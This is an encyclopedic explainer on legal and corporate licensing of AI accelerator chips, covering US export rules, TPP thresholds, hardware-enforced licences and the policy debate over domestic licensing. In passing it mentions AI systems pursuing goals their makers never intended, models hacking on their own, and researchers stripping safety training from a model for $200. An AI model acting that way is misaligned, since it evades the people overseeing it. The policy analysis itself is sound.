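# Legal and corporate rules for licensing AI chips

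## AI chips and the four kinds of licence

An AI chip licence is a permission required to export, buy, own or run an advanced AI processor. Governments grant some of these licences, chip sellers and cloud companies can grant others, and engineers have proposed a version that the processor itself would check. The licences matter to AI policy because developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of these chips, and only a few firms can supply them. Whoever controls access to the chips therefore has some control over who can build the models. Under the best-known scheme, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs civilian export controls, began in October 2022 to require licences for sending the fastest chips to China.

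### The chips and their makers

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which repeats one step an enormous number of times, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. An accelerator has thousands of units that do this step in parallel, while a general-purpose processor does far fewer at once but switches easily between unrelated jobs. Many accelerators descend from graphics processors (GPUs), which draw images in video games; others, such as Google's tensor processing units, were designed for AI from the start. What a chip is called has little legal weight. In a rule that took effect that November, BIS (2023) put GPUs, tensor processors, neural processors and several other designs in one category and sorted them by performance.

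One accelerator is of little use for training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Training work is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, and the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> of them. An H100, the Nvidia accelerator that went on sale in 2022, performs at most about 989 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers and would need some 320 years to reach that figure. Ten thousand H100s would need twelve days at peak speed, or about a month at 40 per cent of peak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. A training run ten times the size of the EU's figure would take a hundred thousand H100s about a month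 at that same rate. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly over fast links, so developers gather them in large clusters. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) treats that need for clusters as the starting point of the export rules.

The supply chain for AI chips depends on a small number of companies. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the accelerators on the open market, and AMD is its main American rival. Google and Amazon design their own, largely for their own data centres. None of the four manufactures its chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the leading chips designed outside China, using lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, the only company that can build the most advanced ones. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. China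 has its own designers and factories, mainly Huawei and SMIC, but without ASML's best machines they have trailed in both chip speed and production volume.

This concentration is a major reason for licensing chips rather than, say, data or algorithms. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, summarises the usual argument in three properties: large training runs are detectable, since they draw a great deal of power in a physical place; access to chips is excludable; and operations are quantifiable. Excludability is the most fragile of these, because a government can exclude a buyer only while there is no other seller, and Ansari judges that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes such controls workable is getting shorter. Quantifiability has a weakness too, because regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own figures for the computing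 they used, with no independent technical way to check them.

### How the rules measure a chip

American export law needs a number that separates controlled chips from ordinary ones. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers normally print the doubled figure on data sheets as TOPS or teraFLOPS, so the formula amounts to the printed speed times the bit length.

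Bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and halving the length can often double a chip's speed. Multiplying the speed by the bit length cancels that gain, so a manufacturer cannot make a chip look faster, or a slower format look harmless, by choosing which speed to quote. If a chip's formats yield different values, the highest one counts.

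For the H100 at 16 bits:

$$989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

At 8 bits the chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 gives practically the same result. Nvidia also advertises about 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit work, but that figure assumes "sparse" matrices, in which the chip can skip a set share of zeros. BIS counts only the speed for dense matrices, where the chip skips nothing, so using the sparse figure in the formula gives double the correct TPP.

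Under the 2023 text, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the top controlled class. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is in the same class if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. (The area counts only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors.) Without the density test, a designer could split one large processor into several small ones, each below 4,800, and leave the customer to wire them together.

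TPP also adds up across chips. Applicants for an export licence must state the total for each item, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. BIS also used total TPP in November 2026, when it extended its controls to foreign data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies and set the threshold at 12 million. At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750, citing TechCrunch.

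TPP measures peak arithmetic but leaves out memory, which matters to buyers. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but far more memory, which makes it the better chip for many AI jobs.

### What a licence is, and who can grant one

A licence is permission to do something otherwise prohibited, given by someone with the power to lift the prohibition for a particular person or case. A certificate that says a buyer is trustworthy is not a licence if the buyer was allowed to make the purchase without it.

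A licence also does not require anyone to use it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

Four kinds come up in the debate over AI chips.

| Kind | Who grants it | What it permits | What follows without it |
|---|---|---|---|
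| Export licence | A government; in the US, BIS | Sending a controlled chip abroad, or passing it on once it is there | The shipment is unlawful, and a wilful violation is a crime |
| Domestic licence | A government; no US agency does so today | Buying, owning or running chips inside the country | Whatever penalty the legislature chooses |
| Private licence | A chip seller, a software owner or a cloud provider | Uses that a contract or an intellectual property right reserves | A civil claim, or the loss of supply, support or access |
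| Hardware-enforced licence | Whoever holds the key that signs the permission | Running the chip at full capacity | The chip slows down or stops |

Export licences are the only kind already used on a large scale for AI chips. Before the November 2026 rule, they covered roughly 40 countries, plus companies anywhere in the world with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other states, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS reviews the applications. For example, under the policy in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), it considers requests to sell the H200 to China case by case, provided that the sale meets certain security requirements. The controls also apply when a chip's owner resells it abroad, and since November 2026 they can apply when its use changes. According to National Law Review's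 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a chip already installed in a foreign data centre may need a new authorisation if the operator starts renting its capacity to restricted customers.

Domestic proposals for "licensing AI" often concern something other than chips. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum by the legal research group LawAI, distinguishes licences for hardware, for creating frontier models and for disseminating them. Only the first is a chip licence. The bills before Congress in late 2026 mostly deal with something other than hardware. The Ban Superintelligence Act would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence to grant permits for work on "advanced" AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would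 require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A domestic chip licence would apply earlier, when the company orders its hardware or switches it on.

A company cannot make anything illegal, so a private licence has to rely on a prohibition that already exists in general law. A cloud provider owns the chips it rents out, so the customer may use them only as the contract allows. A software owner can rely on copyright. A company that sells a chip outright has mainly the promises the buyer made at the time, and any leverage that comes from the buyer wanting to order more. Nvidia has provided an example of such leverage. According to Lau and colleagues, it announced in late 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. Such a condition needs no government approval,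 and a provider that refuses presumably risks losing its priority for the next generation of chips.

The hardware-enforced licence differs from the other three kinds in that it is defined by how the permission takes effect, rather than by who grants it and over what. The chip would check for a signed, expiring digital permission before working at full capacity. A ministry, the manufacturer or an international body could sign the permission, so the same design could serve any of the other kinds. BIS might one day grant an export licence on condition that the chip carry such a check, and the owner would then need two permissions for one machine. A person can break the terms of an ordinary licence and face a penalty, whereas the hardware version is meant to block the forbidden act.

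It is also the least mature of the four. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and put on-chip metering, which includes designs with a licence check, among those that still need research and development. He cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to build such a system, and that the new chips would need four more years to spread widely enough.

### Rules that resemble a licence

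Governments can also regulate chips without requiring licences, and a debate about "licensing" can easily be about one of these other methods. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the office in charge never replies. A company that needs a licence has to wait, because the activity stays prohibited until the office approves it, while a company regulated by the other methods can go ahead.

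Registration puts a chip and its owner on a list. The owner files the details and needs nobody's consent, provided that the registrar has no power to refuse. Reporting is looser still, since it only requires information about an activity that is lawful whether or not it is reported. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, for example, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful models, including the results of safety tests. LawAI notes that the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President survey industry for national defence. A developer could break the law by failing to report, but it did not need approval under the order to train a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In a newer example, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their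 GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

A product standard regulates the product itself. A legislature could require every accelerator on the market to contain a tamper-resistant counter of operations, and any customer could then buy a compliant chip. A tax raises the price, but anyone who pays it can buy, and the tax office has no say in who the buyer is. Import duties work the same way. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* lists semiconductors among the imports that the Commerce Secretary is investigating under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which can lead to tariffs. A tariff could make chips more expensive for every American developer without giving any official the power to choose among them.

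The test distinguishes between pending bills that press reports tend to group together. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market if the regulator said nothing, so the bill creates a licence. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would require models to meet government standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, this is a standard with a veto, which stops a release only if the Secretary uses it.

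Real schemes combine these instruments. Chip shipments to five countries that BIS added in November 2026, including Malaysia and Singapore, need a licence unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States that meets reporting requirements.

Some schemes are harder to classify. If anyone may own an accelerator but must register it, the scheme is registration, even if the law fines owners who forget. It becomes a licence if possessing an unlisted chip is an offence and the registrar can refuse an owner's application or remove a chip from the list. The owner then needs permission to hold the chip, even if the statute still calls the scheme a register.

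A second case is a chip sold outright whose software needs a paid subscription. The buyer needs no licence for the chip but holds a private licence for the software, backed by copyright. The subscription is a convenience if free software runs the chip nearly as well, but if no other software runs it, the software owner has something close to a veto over the chip's use, even though the buyer fully owns the chip. If the chip's own circuits disable it when the subscription lapses, the arrangement is a hardware-enforced licence with a commercial purpose.

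A permit that officials always grant on request is the most instructive case, because American law has contained something close to it. In 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of approval for some of the destinations that required a licence, and a presumption of denial for China and others. A permit with a presumption of approval is still a licence, because shipping before approval is unlawful and the agency can change its answer without changing the prohibition. BIS loosened its policy in this way in January 2026, when it began to review H200 exports to China case by case, and it could have tightened the policy just as easily. If a statute obliges officials to approve every complete application, they have no discretion, and the permit loses most of what separates a licence from registration.

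### The gap in American law

US law requires a licence for many exports of AI chips. A developer that wanted to put 100,000 accelerators in China, for example, would need one from BIS. A US company that buys the same chips for use at home does not need permission from a federal agency to own them or to train a frontier model on them, though a site in Texas with that many accelerators would need the same building and environmental permits as any large industrial site.

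The position had not changed by early December 2026, despite the political attention. The bills described above had not become law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord the heads of the leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. LawAI wrote its memorandum while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, and even then concluded that a full licensing regime for hardware and models would likely require substantial new legislation.

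The gap is narrower when a model is released. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be "in effect formalizing" the Trump administration's current approach to new models, which suggests that a developer may already need informal approval before releasing one. But the export rules for buying chips and training on them depend on where the chip goes and where its user is headquartered, and an American company training in America meets both conditions whatever the size of the model.

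## When a licence requirement is justified

Anyone who wants to close the gap in American law with a domestic chip licence has to show more than that AI is dangerous, because the licence would also hold up a great deal of harmless work. The argument for a licence has five premises:

1. Some uses of frontier AI could cause severe harm.
2. Courts and regulators could not repair that harm, or deter it well enough, after the fact.
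3. Causing it takes a large amount of computing.
4. Governments can detect, withhold and count the chips that supply the computing.
5. A licence costs less than the harm it prevents.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contains most of this reasoning but does not recommend a chip licence. If any premise of the argument fails, a licence would be hard to defend, though a register or a reporting duty might still make sense.

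### Severe harm that nobody can undo

The harms that Sastry and colleagues have in mind include biological weapons, mass surveillance and AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds models that could do the research for a more dangerous successor. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his paper is about keeping governments able to halt frontier development.)

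The obvious objection is that these are forecasts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for licensing AI models, accepted this objection for the systems of its day and said that the burden of licensing them might be out of proportion to the risk. The evidence has grown since then, mainly on hacking. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, and many later incidents of models hacking on their own. For engineered pathogens and loss of control, legislators still have to rely more on expert judgement about what models will soon be able to do.

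Governments usually let people act and make them pay for any damage, so severity alone doesn't justify a licence. Sastry and colleagues make an exception for harm so large that nobody could compensate for it. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is $1 billion and it has reason to spend far too little on safety. Compulsory insurance would fix this incentive only if some insurer could pay a trillion-dollar claim.

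Barnett gives a further reason to act early. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about one terabyte for the largest open models, so anyone can copy them, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

Critics of chip licences argue that liability, or rules on the models themselves, would be better targeted because they apply to the conduct that causes the damage. Sastry and colleagues reply that rules on deployment miss stolen models, copies running on modest hardware, and models that do harm inside the developer's own network before any release. This is a good argument for regulating training, but a permit to train a model would do that without restricting chip sales. A chip licence adds something only against a developer who would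 ignore the training rules or whom the regulator cannot detect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests roughly this use, in which access to the latest chips could depend on taking part in a scheme of model regulation.

### How much computing the harm takes

General-purpose models have become more capable, fairly predictably, as developers have put more computing power into them. But some dangerous work needs little computing power. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, at most a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Researchers also stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues report both cases and concede that controls on chips cannot address them. The link between computing power and danger therefore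 holds, at best, for harms from large general models.

Better algorithms threaten it even there. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a training run that takes *N*<sub>0</sub> chips today will take

$$N(t) = \frac{N_0}{g^{t}}$$

chips after *t* years, and one chip will be enough after ln *N*<sub>0</sub> / ln *g* years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works through the case of a threefold annual gain, in which a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

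Nobody knows *g* with much precision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six, from a 2024 study, while Barnett cites estimates from three to sixty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability and found efficiency gains higher than earlier work had, though broadly consistent with it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports 3.22, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75, but that figure comes from the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, so it is only indirect evidence about training. The spread makes a great difference to how long a threshold of 10,000 H100s would last:

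| Yearly gain | Source of the figure | H100s needed after two years | Years until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2,500 | 13.3 |
| 3× | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1,100 | 8.4 |
| 6× | High end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 280 | 5.1 |
| 60× | High end, Barnett | 3 | 2.2 |

These figures assume a steady rate, training runs of the same length, and gains that work as well on small machines as on large ones. The last assumption may be wrong. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at larger scale, so a developer with few chips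 would gain less than the headline rates suggest. The finding rests partly on extrapolation, and it weakens the efficiency objection but does not refute it.

Sastry and colleagues argue instead that the frontier moves too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year, so the most capable model at any moment still comes from one of the few firms with enormous clusters. This argument works if the danger comes from a model being ahead of everyone else's defences. In that case the threshold can rise with the frontier, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes, and the licence stays confined to a few companies. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, the threshold has to fall every year, and the licence spreads from the largest firms to universities and ordinary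 businesses. A single threshold therefore cannot address both kinds of danger. For fixed abilities, a chip licence mostly delays their spread, and its value depends on what governments do in the meantime.

Developers can also split a training run among several cloud providers, each of which would see only a job too small to report. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes this method and notes that the providers would struggle to spot it without sharing information. The developer would still need the chips, so a licence requirement would still apply if it counted all the chips the developer owns or rents, rather than only those in a single building.

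### Detecting, withholding and counting chips

Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues estimate that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and they cite a figure of only about 140 data centres worldwide with capacities above roughly 100 megawatts in 2023. But a satellite image of a building doesn't show whether it holds AI chips or what they are doing, and an operator might build underground. The operator's own records help, and Ansari reports that software has used such data to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Those tests assumed a cooperative cloud provider, and nobody has systematically tried the method against a customer who disguises the work.

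Chips are also easier to withhold than the other ingredients of AI. Two people can use the same algorithm or dataset at once, but not the same processor cycle, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect everyone else. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But buyers can also get around hardware controls by smuggling chips or using more of the weaker ones, and those who cannot get American chips have more reason to pay for a rival supply chain. Cremean (2025) argues on such grounds in *AI Export Controls* that US controls on AI hardware have marginal short-term benefits at best and may do more harm than good. Her argument concerns exports; a licence for chips used at home would face less cross-border smuggling, but some developers would probably move their training abroad.

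Counting chips is the easiest of the three, since they come in units with published speeds. But a count measures only how much computing a cluster can do, not what it is used for. Most AI computing goes into running finished models for users, and Amazon's cloud business once put the share at 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. A licence requirement for large clusters would therefore apply mainly to search, translation and chatbots.

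Advocates usually answer this objection by pointing out that few chips would need a licence. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Licensing only these chips leaves out phones, laptops and games consoles, which matters for privacy, but it doesn't separate dangerous work from harmless work inside a large data centre. Only a condition on use could do that, such as letting the owner serve customers freely but requiring approval for a very large training run, and such a condition would turn the chip licence mostly into a training licence.

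### What a licence costs, and who gains from it

The direct burden of a licence requirement could be small. Only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year each, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost at least $100 million at early 2024 cloud prices, far more than a university laboratory could afford.

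Licensing may still favour incumbents. If an application costs $5 million in lawyers and audits, it adds 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.05 per cent to that of a $10 billion one. Large firms can also shape the rules, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that such capture need not involve corruption. An agency may depend on the companies it regulates for its knowledge of the technology. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges the danger and proposes support for smaller applicants, independent expertise and a waiting period before officials take jobs in the industry. A high threshold also helps by exempting start-ups, but the challenger that matters most to competition is the one about to cross the threshold and need a licence.

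Official discretion is the more serious worry. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects that the standards are secret and that a president could use them to reward friends and punish enemies.

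That case concerned models, but control over chips would give officials more power over a firm. Withholding chips can stop a firm's research, its next model and the growth of the service it already sells, whereas blocking a model stops one product. Judicial review offers some protection against an unfair refusal but poor protection against delay, because an agency can badly damage a firm by leaving its application unanswered while competitors build.

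### The case for restraint

The International Center for Law & Economics argues against early AI regulation in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, a submission to the White House's science office. It says AI is a general-purpose technology, most of whose uses can't yet be predicted, so rules written now will probably forbid useful things and miss real harms, while their fixed costs keep small firms out. It notes that existing statutes on fraud, discrimination and product safety already apply, whatever tool the offender used. It also argues that waiting has "option value" because regulators can write better rules later, whereas a bad rule adopted now would stay in force without the competition that removes bad products.

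Its model is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which for years barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from setting safety rules for private human spaceflight unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to warn passengers in writing and obtain their consent. The Center credits the policy with a thriving space industry and calls it a way of gathering information before regulating, rather than doing nothing.

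Much of this argument is persuasive for the submission's examples, which include medical software, credit scoring and self-driving vehicles. It is weaker for harms that no defendant could pay for. The precedent is also weaker evidence against licences than it looks, because Congress postponed the detailed design rules but let the FAA keep its power to license every launch.

Both sides can also appeal to option value. Barnett classes the spread of untracked hardware as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so a government that waits may lose the option of acting, whereas Congress can repeal a licence requirement. Advocates of restraint reply that Congress rarely does so, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites telecommunications rules that shaped the industry long after they had become obsolete. The disagreement is largely about whether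 an unnecessary requirement or a harmful delay would be harder to reverse. A requirement that expires unless Congress renews it would meet part of the objection, and the Center asks for sunset clauses in future AI rules.

### Uranium and aircraft

Nuclear material is the usual precedent for licensing AI chips. Enriching uranium takes scarce, expensive equipment, and inspectors can measure the product. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that developers of American nuclear plants need permission to build and a licence to operate. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their supply chain depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Sastry and colleagues.

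The comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium also fails in three ways. Border detectors can pick up radiation from uranium, but chips emit none. Physics fixes the minimum amount of enriched uranium that a bomb needs, while the computing needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling. Most importantly, someone who steals a bomb design still has to find the uranium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model, which is the step the chip licence was meant to control.

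Aviation offers a precedent for regulating a product before anyone sells it. The FAA approves an aircraft's design and then its manufacture, and *Frontier AI Regulation* points out that even an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate for test flights. But the FAA examines the aircraft itself, using tests that engineers broadly accept. A chip regulator would have to assess the buyer of a component before the finished product existed, rather like requiring a permit to buy jet engines because the customer might build an unsafe aircraft.

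### Tests for a licence, and three invented laws

A licence that answered these objections would have to meet seven conditions:

1. A legislature has clearly granted the power. Mark and Scher expect American courts to insist on this for the approval of AI models.
2. The law states the harm it is meant to prevent, so that a court can tell when officials use it for something else.
3. The threshold follows from that harm, on evidence that smaller amounts of computing are unlikely to cause it.
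4. Applicants can read the criteria before they apply.
5. The agency decides by a deadline and gives reasons, and the applicant can appeal to a court.
6. The rule has a review date. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least every year, and at a threefold annual gain in efficiency a two-year-old threshold is already wrong by a factor of nine.
7. No less restrictive measure would do the job.

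American export law already contains something close to the last condition. According to Cremean, before officials control an emerging technology, they must weigh its development abroad, the effect of the control on development at home, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread.

Suppose first that Congress required a licence for every data-centre GPU. The law could meet the procedural conditions, but its threshold would still be too low. A hospital with one server of eight H100s, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would need about a century to train a model that reached the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The server might be able to run a dangerous model that someone else had trained, so a leak of such a model could provide the connection to harm that the law's threshold otherwise lacks. Even then, a register would be the milder measure to try first, unless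 officials had good reason to refuse licences to particular owners.

A licence for clusters above a set size comes closer to meeting the conditions. The limit could be 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, counted across everything a company owns or rents. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about ten months. The law would affect few companies, and its threshold could rest on evidence about what models trained at that scale can do. The last condition is the hard one to meet, because a legislature would have to explain why reports, combined with rules on training, were not enough. For clusters, the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 began at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The best justification for a licence would be evidence that some developers conceal their training runs or ignore the rules, and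 without that evidence the licence looks premature.

The third law would apply only in a declared emergency. It would impose no burden in ordinary times and could address a specific threat, and Mark and Scher think that existing emergency powers might allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. Its weakness is that officials would write the criteria in days, and the President would gain power by declaring the emergency. In a better version, Congress would define the trigger in advance, a court would quickly review the use of the power, and the power would end after perhaps sixty days unless Congress voted to extend it. The Center for American Progress accepts a temporary power over models on similar terms. Most of the relevant hardware would already be running by the time of the emergency, so a chip licence would have to cover use as well as purchase, and officials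 could enforce it only if they already had a list of who owned the large clusters.

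## Export licences for AI chips

Export controls meet the first of the conditions listed above most easily, because Congress has written the power into a statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) directs the President to control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction, whether an American or a foreigner carries out the transaction. An item is a commodity, software or technology. A re-export goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country, so it can happen without anyone moving the chip. BIS's newest controls rely heavily on this definition of in-country transfer.

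The Commerce Secretary exercises most of these powers through BIS. Under ECRA's statement of policy, controls should go no further than national security or foreign policy requires, and officials should first consider the effect on the American economy. A company would struggle to enforce this policy in court, because ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that normally lets the public comment on new rules and challenge them. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction and require no proof of intent.

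### When a chip needs a licence

BIS lists the chips and countries in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), not in ECRA. Under the EAR, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its end user, its end use and what the exporter knows.

Controlled items have an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI accelerators fall under 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them under 4A090. Some products in other categories that contain equally fast chips carry the suffix ".z". The top class of processors, 3A090.a, is the one with the TPP line of 4,800 described earlier. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) sets out a lower class, 3A090.b, which a chip can enter in two ways:

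- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, shows that a designer can keep a chip just below both thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9.

BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the total at 22. The chip rules name Macau separately. An H100 sent to a Japanese company in Japan ordinarily needs no licence, but one sent to the Japanese subsidiary of a Beijing company does, because the requirement depends on where both the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

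An end-use control can require a licence even when the country and the buyer don't trigger one, for instance if the item will help someone build a missile. Such controls usually depend on what the exporter knows about the end use, and under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge if the exporter deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* therefore advises exporters to look first for "red flags". A separate list from the bureau gives examples for AI chips. One is a data centre that can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run what it has ordered, which suggests the chips are going somewhere else. Another is a cloud provider that can't confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China.

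Some transactions qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission to ship without applying, on conditions that BIS sets in advance.

### Chips made outside the United States

The EAR cover the H100 even though TSMC makes it in Taiwan and a chip bound for Malaysia need never pass through the United States. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, the EAR apply to items of US origin, items exported from the United States, and foreign products with more than a minimal share of US content, normally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for sanctioned destinations. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also apply to certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment.

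That last ground reaches furthest. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product with no American parts that never enters the United States can still fall under BIS's control because a factory made it on American-designed equipment. Such broad jurisdiction works partly because chipmakers can't easily do without American design software and tools, and partly because BIS can cut off a foreign company that ignores its rules.

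BIS kept the worldwide version of the direct product rule for advanced chips when it revised its controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to National Law Review, a foreign-made chip also remains controlled after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server, so a buyer can't avoid the rule by buying the whole server.

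### Letters to a single company

BIS can require a licence without writing a general rule. Several sections of the EAR let it inform one company that a named item now needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that someone will divert it to a forbidden use. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once.

On 26 August 2022, Nvidia received a letter from the US government requiring a licence to send the A100, then the company's leading accelerator, and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The requirement also covered future chips of similar performance. The government cited the risk of military use. Nvidia told investors that the letter put about $400 million of expected sales for the quarter at risk. AMD received a similar letter. BIS published its general rule six weeks later.

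A letter can also catch a chip that complies with the published limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China, though the chip fell just outside both classes of 3A090, and the company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments. (The Commerce Department used a letter again in June 2026, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models.)

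A letter's speed is useful when a company is about to ship a dangerous item and a new regulation would take months. But the letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor with a comparable product can keep selling until it receives one too. Outsiders may not learn of the requirement unless the company discloses it. A letter therefore fails one of the tests in the last section, that applicants should be able to read the criteria beforehand. It is easier to defend as a temporary measure until a rule is published, as in 2022, than as a permanent arrangement.

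### From the October 2022 rule to the May 2026 guidance

The October 2022 rule applied the letters' approach to every exporter. It covered chips with roughly the A100's processing speed and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ended those sales by replacing the link test with one based on performance density. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that BIS had also seen Chinese buyers obtain restricted goods through third countries. BIS extended licence requirements to more destinations, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

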